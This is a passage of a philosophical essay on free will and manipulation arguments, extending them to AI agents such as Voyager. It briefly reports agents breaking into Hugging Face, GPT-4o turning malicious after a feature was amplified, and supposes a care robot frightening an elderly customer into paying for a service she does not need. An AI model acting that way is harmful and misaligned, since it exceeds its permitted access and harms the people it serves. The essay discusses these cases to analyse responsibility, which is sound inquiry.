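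The timing studies fit premise 5 well enough. They support the idea that a mechanism produces human actions, but they don't show that only one action was ever possible, because the noise in Schurger's model might be truly random or might come from a deterministic process.

A compatibilist has no reason to object just because a decision has an early cause in the brain, since it would be strange if it had no cause. She would have reason to worry if people would have acted the same way whatever their conscious reasons. Libet's task cannot test this, because it gives people no reason to choose one moment over another. *Action fluency and conscious intention* lists four features that help make an action voluntary: the agent is conscious of it, it is spontaneous, nothing outside immediately triggers it, and it serves a goal or responds to reasons. Bending a wrist on a whim has the first three but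 hardly any of the fourth, the one compatibilists such as Fischer and Ravizza care about most.

The charity experiment gives better evidence here, because people's values strongly affected which key they pressed, but only when the money depended on it. An epiphenomenalist can still say, as about pain, that the brain states behind those values were the only cause of the key presses, and no timing study has refuted that.

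Libertarians can also accept Libet's results. *Free Will, Determinism, and Epiphenomenalism* argues that his studies give no good reason to doubt libertarian freedom, and brain activity that comes before a decision need not determine it. But Schurger's fluctuations, like a coin toss, are not the kind of freedom libertarians want.

### Sapolsky and Mitchell

Two books from 2023 use much of the same biology and reach opposite conclusions. Robert Sapolsky, a neurobiologist at Stanford, argues in *Determined* that nobody has free will. Kevin Mitchell, a geneticist at Trinity College Dublin, argues in *Free Agents* that evolution gave it to us.

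Neither Sapolsky nor Mitchell relies on Libet's experiment. Sapolsky compares the debate about the build-up of brain activity to judging a film by its last three minutes. It doesn't matter to him whether the intention comes before or after that activity, because he wants to know where the intention came from. He traces it back from the neurons that fired a second ago to the morning's hormones, the person's adolescence, childhood, time in the womb and genes, and the culture of her ancestors. He finds no point at which she could have acted as a cause independent of these influences. Mitchell thinks Libet's students had no reason to prefer one moment to another, so they let noise in the brain determine when they moved. He considers this a sensible use of noise, but not a model of how people make decisions they care about.

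Sapolsky and Mitchell disagree about whether genes and history together leave only one action open, which is the second of the three meanings of "preprogrammed". Sapolsky accepts this premise for human behaviour, while Mitchell rejects it because he thinks that physics at the smallest scale is not deterministic and does not fully fix what the brain's parts will do next. In his view, the organism as a whole can then determine what happens, based on what things mean to it and what it is trying to achieve.

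Suppose a woman in the charity experiment gives the $1,000 to a hospice because its nurses looked after her father. Sapolsky would say that her father's illness, her upbringing and her biology made her a person who would act on that reason, and that she chose none of them. Mitchell could agree that they shaped her, but he would deny that they had already settled her choice when the two names appeared on the screen.

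Showing that the choice was open would not answer Sapolsky, who thinks that chance in the brain gives nobody control. Mitchell would have to show that the woman herself settled it, and Sapolsky would then ask what made her settle it that way. If the answer is that the hospice had been kind to her father, a compatibilist will think a free choice can come about this way, even if Sapolsky is right that nothing else could have happened.

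## Ernie and Professor Plum, people designed to act

Sapolsky traces a choice back through a person's upbringing and genes and finds many causes, but nobody who arranged them to produce that choice. Philosophers have invented characters, such as Ernie and Professor Plum, whose causes somebody did arrange. They use these characters to make what is called a manipulation argument: if a designed person is not free, and an ordinary person in a deterministic world differs from him in no way that matters, then the ordinary person isn't free either. If the argument fails because being designed does matter, machines may have a weaker claim to free will than people, since every machine has a maker.

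### A goddess and a zygote

The best-known case of design comes from Alfred Mele's *Free Will and Luck* (2006). Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe, wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She knows the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, so she can work out what any arrangement of atoms will lead to. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, in a woman named Mary, and chooses its atoms so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who will bring the event about. Thirty years later Ernie, who has excellent self-control, deliberates rationally, judges that a certain act is best and performs it. Mele doesn't specify the act, but we can suppose that Ernie kills a man called Jones for selfish reasons.

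Mele's zygote argument then runs:

1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not a free agent and is not morally responsible for anything.
2. In every respect that matters to freedom and responsibility, an ordinary zygote in a deterministic universe comes about in the same way as Ernie's.
3. So determinism rules out freedom and moral responsibility.

Mele does not claim that the argument succeeds, but it has kept him from endorsing compatibilism. Premise 2 is plausible because Diana does nothing to Ernie after the first moment. He grows up like anyone else, and by age thirty he has whatever powers of reasoning a compatibilist might require.

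Diana has the knowledge of Laplace's imaginary intelligence, and the same doubts apply to her. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, a survey of the debate, mention Deery and Nahmias's objection that nobody like Diana could predict Ernie perfectly, even in a deterministic universe. The objection probably matters little. Suppose her plan had one chance in a hundred of failing, because Ernie might faint just before he decided. If he didn't faint and killed Jones, he would hardly seem more responsible than if the plan had been certain to work.

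Mickelson (2020) raises a different objection in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, that the premises show at most that nobody in a deterministic universe is free, not that determinism is the reason. Everyone in a doctor's waiting room may be ill, but the room didn't make them ill. In an earlier paper, Mickelson suggested another reason, that Ernie lacks free will because he did not create himself. Nobody creates herself in an undetermined universe either, so accepting this explanation leads to a view close to Galen Strawson's scepticism about free will.

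### Four Professor Plums

Derk Pereboom's four-case argument moves in stages toward the case of an ordinary person. In each case, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons in a deterministic world and meets the usual compatibilist conditions. For instance, he can respond to reasons, and he approves of the desire that moves him.

| Case | What makes Plum's reasoning so selfish | Does anyone else intend the killing? |
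|---|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists press a button just before he starts to deliberate | Yes |
| 2 | Neuroscientists program him at the start of his life | Yes |
| 3 | A selfish society brings him up to reason this way | No |
| 4 | Ordinary causes in a deterministic world | No |

Pereboom expects readers to judge that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He then argues that no two neighbouring cases differ in any way that matters to responsibility, and that Plum is therefore not responsible in Case 4 either. He thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that causes outside Plum's control determined his decision.

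Pereboom asks whether Plum deserves blame for what he did, regardless of whether blaming him would do any good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* separates this question from whether Plum has free will. Someone could believe that Plum was able to spare White and still think that nobody ever deserves to suffer for a crime.

### Holding the designed man responsible

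Michael McKenna calls a compatibilist's reply *hard-line* if it accepts that the manipulated person is responsible. Harry Frankfurt gives this kind of reply, holding that how freely someone acts does not depend on where the conditions that led to the choice came from. On his view, Ernie is as free as anybody else who reasons as he does, and so is Plum in Case 1. The obvious objection is that Frankfurt has to blame Plum for a murder he committed because somebody pressed a button. McKenna (2014), in *Resisting the manipulation argument*, admits that the opposite judgement is attractive.

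Patrick Todd argues that opponents of compatibilism don't need to claim that Ernie is blameless. They need only claim that he is somewhat less to blame than usual, because ordinary people in a deterministic world would then be less to blame too, and Todd thinks compatibilists can't accept this. Some compatibilists reply that they can, since people with reduced responsibility are still responsible.

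Hard-liners also try to explain why Ernie seems blameless when, in their view, he isn't. In *Zygote Argument Remixed*, John Martin Fischer replaces the goddess Diana with an ordinary couple, John and Mary. He argues that even if they conceived Ernie with quite specific intentions about what he would do, this doesn't affect whether Ernie is responsible for doing it thirty years later. Fischer is surely right about parents who merely hope. If two doctors have a child because they want another surgeon in the family, and she becomes one, their wish does not make her choice of career less free. But Diana did more than intend an outcome, because she selected Ernie's atoms. His case may therefore differ from the surgeon's even if an intention alone doesn't affect responsibility.

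Another suggestion is that people are so angry with the manipulator that they forget to blame the person who acted. One way to test this is to compare a case that has a manipulator with one that doesn't. Mele imagines Sally, one of the kindest people on earth, whose values a team of psychologists replaces overnight with those of a killer named Chuck. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour, finds that the desire fits her new values perfectly, and kills him. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who undergoes the same change because of a freak electromagnetic storm. Anyone who excuses Natalie can't be doing so out of anger at a manipulator.

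The same test gives a different result for Ernie. If lightning had happened to arrange his zygote exactly as Diana did, few people would think the lightning excused him for killing Jones. An incompatibilist would excuse him, but because the universe is deterministic, not because of the lightning. So the two stories may seem troubling for different reasons. Sally has lost her own values, which is disturbing whatever the cause, whereas the only unusual thing about Ernie is that Diana designed him.

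McKenna has also proposed a milder version of the hard line for people like Sally. In this version, she is as responsible for killing her neighbour as Chuck is for the murder he committed, but Chuck is responsible for more, because he deliberately made himself into someone who enjoys killing.

### Running the series backwards

Let R₁ stand for whether Plum is responsible in Case 1, R₂ for whether he is responsible in Case 2, and so on. If Pereboom's comparisons are correct, they establish only that

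R₁ = R₂ = R₃ = R₄

This leaves open whether the shared answer is yes or no. Pereboom starts with "no" in Case 1 and carries that answer through to Case 4. McKenna starts with Case 4. He argues that an open-minded inquirer has no decisive reason to deny that an ordinary person in a deterministic world is responsible, so she should be undecided about that case. The same comparisons should then leave her undecided about Case 1.

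Which direction is better depends on which verdict deserves more confidence. Suppose that someone is 90% sure that Plum is not responsible in Case 1 and 70% sure that he is responsible in Case 4. The probability that she is right about both is at least

0.9 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.6

If she is right about both, one of the steps between the cases must make a difference. She should therefore be at least 60% confident that Pereboom has overlooked something, even if she can't say what. Pereboom would object that nobody is entitled to be 70% sure about Case 4 before working out whether determinism rules out responsibility. If she is only 50% sure about Case 4, the minimum falls to 40%.

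McKenna's reversal is therefore a good defence, but it gives no positive reason to think that Plum is responsible. The closest he comes to giving one is a comparison with real people who change suddenly without choosing to, as some new parents and religious converts report. We still hold a father responsible for what he does after his daughter's birth changes his priorities. The comparison with Sally is imperfect, though, because most new fathers keep many of their old values and can judge the new ones by them.

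### Looking for a difference

Defenders of a *soft-line* reply agree that the manipulated person is not responsible but deny that ordinary people are in the same position. Pereboom points out in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin* that this commits the defenders to some plausible condition of responsibility that the manipulated person fails to meet.

The condition might concern the person's history. Chuck and Sally reason alike when they kill, but Chuck worked on his own character for years, while the psychologists bypassed Sally's ability to assess and revise her values. A compatibilist can therefore blame Chuck and excuse Sally. The compatibilist can also excuse Plum, because the button produces a way of reasoning that he never had a chance to assess. In *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, Buckareff (2025) argues that Plum in Case 1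 is not even acting intentionally.

Case 1 has changed over the years, partly because of objections like this. In an older version, the neuroscientists had created Plum and could manipulate him directly at any time. Demetriou's reply in *The Soft-line Solution* amounts to a dilemma. If the neuroscientists take over Plum's thinking, he is no longer an agent, unlike ordinary people. If they leave his agency intact, it is no longer obvious that he isn't responsible. In the newer version, they press the button once and Plum does the rest of the reasoning himself.

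Compatibilists can't use Ernie's history to distinguish him from an ordinary determined person, because Diana finished her work before he had any values or capacities for her to bypass. Soft-line replies usually have this problem, because whatever condition a compatibilist proposes, an opponent can try to invent a manipulated person who meets it.

The remaining difference between Ernie and other people is Diana. Kadri Vihvelin suggests that Ernie seems unfree because he is Diana's tool, and asks whether being a tool is a good reason to excuse him. If it is, Ernie differs from ordinary people, who are nobody's tools, and premise 2 is false. If it isn't, our reluctance to blame him is no evidence for premise 1. In *Manipulation and the zygote argument*, Schlosser also poses a dilemma for manipulation arguments and rejects premise 2. An incompatibilist can answer that outside causes settle what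 everyone in Diana's universe does, and that Diana merely draws attention to this.

Making freedom depend on another person's will also creates a problem. Imagine two men who are identical atom for atom, grow up in identical towns and commit identical murders after identical deliberations. Diana assembled one of them as a zygote, and the other came about by chance. On this view only the second man is free, although no examination of the two could reveal a difference. A defender might reply that a forged banknote can also match a genuine one atom for atom. But a banknote is genuine because it came from the right printer, whereas freedom is supposed to be a kind of control, and the two men control their actions in exactly the same way.

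Manipulation is a problem for libertarians too. Paru, another character in De Marco and Cyr's survey, undergoes the same treatment as Sally but lives in an undetermined world. Until the last moment she might kill a neighbour, kill his twin brother or fall unconscious, and she kills the neighbour. If Paru isn't responsible, determinism can't be the reason. However, De Marco and Cyr know of only one undetermined case in which somebody designs the person from the start, and they think it is hard to construct one in which the designed person meets libertarian conditions and still seems blameless. If Diana could give Ernie only strong motives on both sides, and he then made the decision himself, a libertarian could plausibly hold him responsible, so Ernie is mainly a problem for compatibilists.

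### Why a manipulator weakens blame

All these arguments use judgements about imaginary people, so it matters which features of the stories produce the judgements. Phillips and Shaw (2015), in *Manipulating morality*, told 78 American adults about a government that destroys its own farm machinery and food stores. Hungry factory workers then raid a village, steal its food and kill innocent people. In one version the government does this by mistake, and in the other it secretly wants to provoke the raid. The workers know nothing about the plan, so their situation is the same either way. But when the government had planned the raid, participants blamed the workers less (an average rating of 4.35, against 5.32) and the government more (6.27, against 5.05).

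A second study, with 334 people, is evidence against the idea that the government simply took over some of the workers' blame. The government planned a raid in both versions of the story, but the workers attacked the intended village in one and a different village in the other. Participants blamed the workers slightly less for attacking the intended village (3.89, against 4.27), although they blamed the government almost equally in both versions (6.05 and 6.01). In a later study, with 300 people and four different stories, participants agreed more strongly that the planner had *made* the other person act when the planner intended the act (5.27, against 3.51). They did not think that circumstances such as hunger had pushed the person any harder. Phillips and Shaw conclude that people see a successful planner as controlling the other person from a distance.

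In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) tested the elements of manipulation separately in seven experiments, each with 480 participants. In one of their six stories, a businessman at a café jumps up, knocks over a table and kills a man named Cedric. In the simplest version, a pigeon drops a nut into some coffee, and the businessman would rather kill someone than let the coffee scald him. In the most elaborate version, a tourist on top of a skyscraper wants Cedric dead and drops in a pill that makes the businessman want to kill.

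The versions in between add one element at a time. Whether a pigeon or a person dropped the nut made no detectable difference to the businessman's responsibility ratings, nor did whether the person dropped it on purpose or foresaw that the businessman would jump up. Three other elements lowered his ratings. The table gives the averages for versions in which the businessman, or his counterpart in another story, intended the death. Each average combines answers about moral responsibility, free will, blame and causation on a scale from 1 to 7.

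| What the manipulator adds | Rating without it | Rating with it |
|---|---|---|
| Intending the other person's action | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| Intending the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
| Using a drug or similar means | 5.42 | 3.63 |

Only the last ingredient brought the average below the midpoint of 4. For free will alone, it lowered the rating from 5.23 to 2.78. It was also the only one whose effect clearly ran in one direction. The manipulator's ratings also tended to fall when the businessman intended the death, even though the businessman can't have influenced what the manipulator had already done. So part of the apparent effect of manipulation may be a general tendency to hold people less responsible when somebody else intends the same outcome.

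The drug bypasses the businessman's normal way of forming desires, and Murray and Lombrozo think this defeats manipulation arguments that rely on ordinary intuitions. People hold a manipulated person responsible when there is no bypassing, and a person whose reasoning is bypassed differs from an ordinary person in a deterministic world, whose actions do depend on their own reasoning. This objection is strong against arguments based on Sally or Plum's button, but weaker against the zygote argument, because Diana bypasses nothing and none of the six stories is about someone designed before birth. The pigeon story is also a loose substitute for determinism, since it just describes one event causing another.

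An experiment by Chandra Sripada comes closer to Ernie's case. He told 240 people about Bill, who kills Mrs White after calm deliberation, and Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination. In one version, Dr Z has raised Bill from infancy to want Mrs White dead. In the other, Dr Z never carries out his plan and Bill comes to hate her by chance. People rated Bill's free will lower when Dr Z had manipulated him, but on average they still leaned towards holding him morally responsible. According to Sripada's analysis, 82% of the effect on free will ratings was explained by two beliefs, that the killing did not reflect who Bill was deep down and that his upbringing had left him misinformed. Compatibilists can excuse Bill on either ground, so Sripada concluded that stories like Bill's give no support to incompatibilism.

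Björnsson (2016), in *Outsourcing the deep self*, used a new study to reach almost the opposite conclusion. Most of the effect of manipulation did not depend on doubts about Bill's deep self. People had those doubts largely because they thought factors outside Bill's control ultimately explained what he did, which is the incompatibilist's worry. As with the surveys about feeling robots, the disagreement is hard to settle with questionnaires because researchers have to infer which belief led to which.

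Murray and Lombrozo report that Adam Feltz's participants rated free will, responsibility and blame differently in each of Pereboom's four cases. Feltz also found that participants excused an agent much less when a brain tumour caused the action than when a deliberate manipulator did. Pereboom can reply that his claim is about which differences ought to matter, and that people may react to differences that shouldn't. But if neighbouring cases differ slightly in responsibility, those differences could add up to a large one between Case 1 and Case 4.

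### Makers, parents and evolution

Samuel thought that a machine's apparent intentions are really its programmer's, which would make every machine something like Ernie. Most makers know far less than Diana, however. Imagine a care robot that is sentient and can reason about what to do, and suppose that it frightens an elderly customer, Mrs Hall, into paying for a service she doesn't need. The same weights could have come about in several ways:

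- The maker chose them so that this robot would frighten Mrs Hall on this particular day.
- The maker trained the robot to sell by any means and expected some customers to suffer.
- The maker rewarded the robot for sales and never considered that it might learn to frighten people.
- A power surge altered the weights of a harmless robot before anyone had switched it on.

The robot reasons the same way in all four stories, so a compatibilist such as Frankfurt must give the same verdict on its freedom in each. So must List, whose conditions for free will don't mention an agent's origin. Incompatibilists and sceptics will say the robot is not free in any of them. The origin of the weights affects the robot's freedom only if being subject to another's will takes freedom away. People who believe it does would excuse the robot in the first story, and would have to decide whether the general plan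 in the second is specific enough to make the robot subject to another's will.

The maker's blame does change from story to story. It is greatest in the first two. In the third, it depends on whether the maker should have tested the robot better, and in the fourth, the maker is blameless unless it had neglected some protection against power surges. The break-in at Hugging Face most resembles the third story, because OpenAI had rewarded similar behaviour in training without wanting its agents to attack anyone.

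Blaming the maker does not automatically excuse the robot. If two thieves steal a piano together, one thief's guilt does not reduce the other's. Phillips and Shaw's participants did blame the workers less when the government had planned the raid. But that tendency does not justify excusing the workers, who were just as hungry and murderous in both versions.

A designer may still lose the right to blame what they designed. Todd imagines a God who creates a deterministic universe knowing that Ernie will kill Jones in it, and finds it very strange that this God should then blame Ernie. Todd thinks the best explanation is that Ernie isn't blameworthy. Matt King objects that this would make it equally wrong for anyone to blame Ernie, whereas it seems especially wrong for God to blame him. King's point also applies to the robot. If it deserves any blame, Mrs Hall can blame it, but a maker who planned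 the fraud has no right to.

Makers of machines also differ from Diana because they can keep intervening. When Wang and colleagues turned up one feature in GPT-4o and it began to answer maliciously, they did something much like pressing the neuroscientists' button, though nobody has shown that GPT-4o is sentient. Retraining a sentient robot that already had values would resemble what the psychologists did to Sally. Its first training would be more like the making of Ernie's zygote, because there would be no earlier values to override. A compatibilist who cares about history could therefore call the robot free after its first training and unfree after a secret retraining, even if both produced the same weights. She would still have to say when in training a machine begins to have its own values.

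Evolution had no plan for anyone, so in that respect people resemble the Ernie created by lightning. Upbringing is less clear, because parents, schools and governments do have plans. Robert Kane bases his version of the manipulation argument on *Walden Two*, Skinner's 1948 novel about a community that shapes its citizens' behaviour by conditioning. Ordinary parents also do some conditioning. If they bring up their daughter to be honest and she later returns a lost wallet, their plan has worked, but hardly anyone would say that she returned it unfreely. Perhaps that is because they taught her partly by giving her reasons, which she could question and sometimes reject. If so, her freedom depends on how the plan works, not on whether there is one.

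The maker of a sentient robot could follow the parents' example by training it to examine its values and change them when it finds good reason to. The robot would still be designed, but it would be much less like Plum in Case 1.

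## Voyager and the case for free will in AI agents

Some philosophers think that existing software agents have a kind of free will. A common example is Voyager, a program that played the video game Minecraft in 2023. Minecraft has no fixed goal. Players explore a landscape made of blocks, gather materials and make tools that let them gather better materials.

### How Voyager worked

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, describe how they built the agent around GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. They left GPT-4's weights alone. Ordinary code sent the model requests and acted on its replies, in a loop:

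1. The code told GPT-4 what Voyager was carrying, what was nearby, how healthy and hungry it was, and which tasks it had completed or failed. GPT-4 then proposed a new task that was not too hard.
2. GPT-4 wrote a short program for the task, and the code ran it in the game.
3. If something went wrong, GPT-4 received the error messages and rewrote the program.
4. A separate GPT-4 request checked whether the task was complete. If so, the code stored the program in a skill library. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to another task.

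In one case GPT-4 tried to make an "acacia axe", which does not exist in Minecraft. The game returned an error, and GPT-4 changed the program to make a wooden axe. For a later task, the code searched the library for the five most relevant programs and showed them to GPT-4, which could use them as parts of a longer program.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. The comparison somewhat favors Voyager, because the other agents were not designed for Minecraft and the researchers had to adapt them. There is better evidence that Voyager's library of stored skills helped. Voyager made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none of three without it. AutoGPT, a rival agent, had failed every attempt to make a compass in a new world, but it succeeded in two attempts out of three when the researchers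 gave it the library.

Voyager therefore learned without any change to its weights. It saved what it learned as programs that anyone who knows JavaScript can read, and these are part of the stored state in McCarthy's equation. Premise 4, that the programming is too complex to read, is false for those programs but much more plausible for GPT-4's reasons for proposing one task rather than another.

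Very little of this depended on chance. A setting called temperature controls how random a language model's choices are. Each score is divided by the temperature before the softmax step turns the scores into probabilities. If "cup", "pan" and "lid" score 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 0.1 turns the scores into 20, 10 and 0, and the probability of "pan" falls from about one in four to about one in 22,000. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the option with the highest score. Wang and colleagues used 0.1 for proposing tasks and zero for everything else, so most of the variety in Voyager's behaviour presumably came from the changing situations in the game.

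Voyager is now a historical example. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025, updated July 2026) describes AI systems that pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate dangerous industrial processes. Also in July 2026, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Voyager could affect only a game, but it is simple enough to show what philosophers mean when they call an agent of this kind free.

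### Functional free will

In 2025 the Finnish philosopher Frank Martela argued that Voyager has what he calls *functional free will*. In his abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he explains that an entity has functional free will if observers must assume that it has free will in order to understand and predict its behaviour. Martela thinks they must assume that Voyager has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions, and he says the same of Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone. He does not claim that either is conscious or has "physical free will", in which intentions would alter physical chains of cause and effect.

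Martela calls this the only viable way to explain what Voyager does, which is too strong. Someone who reads Voyager's stored program for making a stone shovel can predict what the program will do without mentioning goals. It is harder to explain why Voyager went looking for stone without saying that it was trying to obtain something new. So Martela's argument is stronger for how Voyager chooses tasks than for how it carries them out.

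In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Porter (2024) had made a related case for language models on their own. Porter gave models moral dilemmas at a temperature of zero and reported that they revised their answers in response to new information. This is some evidence that a deterministic system can respond to reasons. But Porter also says free will requires feeling discomfort on noticing one's own inconsistency, and a revised answer can't show that a model felt uncomfortable.

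In an interview for ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?*, Martela said that we can blame a drone, but its developer carries the main responsibility. He compared the agent to a dog that attacks a child. People blame the dog and try to train it, but its owner is still responsible. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* publicized his position more dramatically, announcing that moral responsibility may move from the developer to the agent.

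### List's three conditions

Martela took his three conditions from the philosopher Christian List, whose own paper on AI and free will is due to appear in the journal *Synthese*. According to List, an agent has free will if it meets all of these conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It pursues goals on the basis of beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and a desire represents how they should be or ranks different outcomes.
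- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions are the difference-making causes of what it does.

A mental state is a difference-making cause of an action if two statements are true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

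List's example is raising his arm to vote "yes" in a committee. Without that intention, he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would have raised his arm even if he had been sitting in a different chair. His intention therefore passes both tests, but the exact state of his brain probably fails the first. If one neuron had fired slightly later, his brain state would have been different, but he would still have voted "yes". List concludes that the intention explains the vote better than the exact brain state does, although the brain produces the intention.

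These conditions exclude sleepwalkers and people acting under compulsion. They don't require an agent to have shaped its own character or to escape the laws of nature, because List thinks that nobody could do either and that judges don't ask defendants to.

List disagrees with Martela on two points. He claims only that an AI system could meet the conditions, not that any current system does. He also avoids the term "functional free will" because it suggests a lesser version of some real, physical kind. List thinks there is no physical kind, since free will belongs to agents and a description in terms of physics doesn't include agents.

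List also differs from Daniel Dennett, who sometimes wrote as if being an agent just meant being a system that people can usefully predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. List treats the success of such explanations as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but doesn't give them the ability.

### Open options in a determined system

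Alternative possibilities are the hardest condition for a computer to meet. If the circuits allow only one next step, the agent seems unable to do anything else. List answers, as he does in his drink-order example, that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe the system.

Suppose an agent in Minecraft has some wood, and its circuits are in one of four states. A fixed rule determines what follows from each state.

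| Circuit state | The agent's goal and belief | What the rule produces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wants a new item, believes it can make a bowl or a boat | Bowl |
| 2 | Wants a new item, believes it can make a bowl or a boat | Bowl |
| 3 | Wants a new item, believes it can make a bowl or a boat | Boat |
| 4 | Wants a new item, believes it can make only a bowl | Bowl |

Let M be the goal and belief that states 1, 2 and 3 have in common. List's idea then amounts to this:

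An outcome is possible given M if at least one circuit state that fits M leads to it.

When the agent is in state 1, only the bowl can follow at the level of circuits. At the level of goals and beliefs, the agent is in M, and either a bowl or a boat can follow. In state 4, the agent has a different belief, and the boat is not possible at either level.

Critics may say that this openness is only ignorance. An observer who knows that the agent is in M, but not which circuit state it is in, can't tell what it will make until she looks at the circuits. But List can reply that M would leave both outcomes open even if everyone knew the circuit state. The table is complete, and this goal and belief still don't determine what the agent makes.

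That reply is right, but it doesn't show that the agent in state 1 is *able* to make a boat. The boat follows from M only through state 3, which the agent is not in and can't put itself in. An incompatibilist will say that List has mistaken a difference between two descriptions for an ability. A compatibilist will answer that when people ask what someone could have done, they hold fixed her situation and perhaps her beliefs, but not the state of every neuron, and the table is consistent with both views.

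The example also raises a difficulty within List's theory. The agent in M has no preference between a bowl and a boat, but most important choices involve strong preferences. List discusses Martin Luther, who allegedly said of his criticism of the Church that he could do no other. List thinks Luther could have recanted, but only by abandoning his values, which he was unwilling to do. By the definition above, there would have to be some state of Luther's brain that fitted his beliefs and values and would have led him to recant, and perhaps there was no such state.

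List also has an argument that doesn't rely on counting brain states. When we explain an action by someone's reasons, we explain why she did one thing *rather than another*, so the explanation assumes that she had both options. He adds that explanations of AI systems usually have this form too. For example, an investigator might ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping.

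However, explaining a choice may only require that the agent *believed* she had the options. John Locke imagined a man who enjoys the company in a room and decides to stay, unaware that somebody has locked the door. We can explain why he stayed rather than left, even though he could not have left. List would have to add that the options were real, and incompatibilists deny that a determined agent has real options.

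### McCarthy's robots

A quarter of a century before List's paper, McCarthy argued in *Free Will: Even for Robots* that useful robots would need free will and that engineers would have to design it. To decide what a component can do, he replaces its output signals and ignores its internal rule entirely. List leaves out much less of the machine when he asks what it can do, ignoring only the details that make no difference to the agent's goals and beliefs.

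McCarthy also separated having choices from knowing about them. He wrote the choices of an agent P in a situation s as a set:

Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)}

An agent's choices in a situation are all the results it can bring about there. A chess program has many choices in this sense but has little information about them as a set. It scores one legal move after another and takes the best. A human player also notices when she has few good moves left, which chess players call a cramped position, and may try to cramp her opponent. McCarthy wanted robots that could notice when they had too few choices and arrange to have more next time.

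Voyager's skill library and its list of failed tasks are a rough record of what it can and can't do, and GPT-4 uses this record to choose the next task. Each new skill makes further tasks possible, so Voyager often increases its own choices. On McCarthy's scale, it would probably have more free will than a chess program, although it keeps no record of possibilities it has never tried.

McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, suggested how a determined agent might come to feel free. One part of the agent generates options using a theory in which several outcomes are possible, and another part selects among them deterministically. The agent would feel free because it can observe the stage at which it has identified its options. This explains Lloyd's feeling of freedom when ordering lunch at a restaurant better than the difficulty of predicting his choice does. He could feel that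 every dish was open to him because he was considering the whole menu.

### Why a chess computer is a hard case

McCarthy attributed a little free will to a chess program, because it considers alternatives, and none to a car. List attributes none to a thermostat or to the chess program, which we can also describe without mentioning goals, as a mechanism that turns each board position into one next position. But List is willing to attribute choices to systems too complex to explain mechanically. This brings back the problem of McCarthy's Martians, because an AI agent would seem to have free will for us but not for them.

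List's test for causal control offers a solution. Martians who had calculated every step of an agent's circuits might still miss part of the explanation for what it does. Suppose the agent makes a boat because it believes there is an island nearby. It would have made the boat in any of a billion slightly different circuit states if it still had that belief, but not without the belief. These facts about the agent hold however fast anyone can calculate. An explanation that mentions the belief is better because it identifies what made the difference, not because it saves work.

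But this defence also works for the chess program. If it gives up its queen because the sacrifice leads to checkmate, it would do the same on a computer with different circuits. The score it assigned to the sacrifice made the difference, not the exact electrical state. List himself notes a related problem, that we may need the program's scoring formula just to write down which position follows which. The mechanical description would then still depend on the program's goal.

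List therefore has to either deny that the chess program has free will by appealing to what is practicable, which makes freedom depend on the observer, or rely on difference-making and accept that the program has it. The second option is less of a problem for his view, because he already accepts that free will comes in degrees. A chess program would then have a very small amount, since it has one goal and can only move pieces.

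### Waiting for instructions

Many AI systems do nothing until somebody gives them an instruction. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that we should therefore see them as collaborating with people who initiate, supervise and manage their actions, rather than as acting on their own.

List replies that a system may have free will while active but not while waiting, like a hibernating animal. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for months and responds to threats that nobody had defined in advance. Voyager is a real example on a smaller scale, since nobody told it what to do between tasks.

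Nyholm's objection is stronger if it concerns the goal rather than the starting signal. GPT-4 chose Voyager's tasks, but Wang and colleagues had instructed it to discover as many different things as possible. Chai and Railton see the same division in later systems, where people mostly supply the final goals, such as a passenger's destination, and the system is free only to form smaller goals and plans to reach them. Humans and other animals, by contrast, can also change their final goals.

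Chai and Railton treat independence as one of seven dimensions of agency. The others are representing the world, having goals, forming expectations, deciding, planning and learning. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and looks for a place to settle on a reef, has some of these capacities, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room. Voyager rates fairly high on planning and learning but low on independence.

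Taking a goal from someone else doesn't usually make people unfree. A translator who accepts whatever book a publisher sends her still chooses her own words. But she could have refused the book or decided it wasn't worth translating. Voyager had no comparable way to reject its goal of exploration. Similarly, Samuel's checkers program could change almost everything about how it played except the value it assigned to its pieces.

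### Chance and living bodies

Other critics think the problem is what these agents are made of. In *Could Artificial Intelligence (AI) Become a Responsible Agent*, the biologists Noble and Noble (2025) argue that only living organisms are agents at present. Organisms constrain random events and use them, from the channels that let charged particles into cells to the immune system, which rapidly mutates its own genes and keeps the versions that work. Noble and Noble compare choice in living things to poker rather than chess, because it is social, intuitive and unpredictable even in principle. They don't think adding random numbers to an algorithm reproduces this.

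Voyager had a simple version of the pattern. A slightly random process proposed tasks, and later checks determined which programs to keep. Noble and Noble can answer that this happened at only one level, whereas an organism uses chance at every level from molecules to social life. That difference is real, but they still need to argue that responsibility depends on it. If a woman decides to return a wallet because she thinks of how its owner must feel, it isn't clear why her freedom should depend on whether the channels in her cells open at random.

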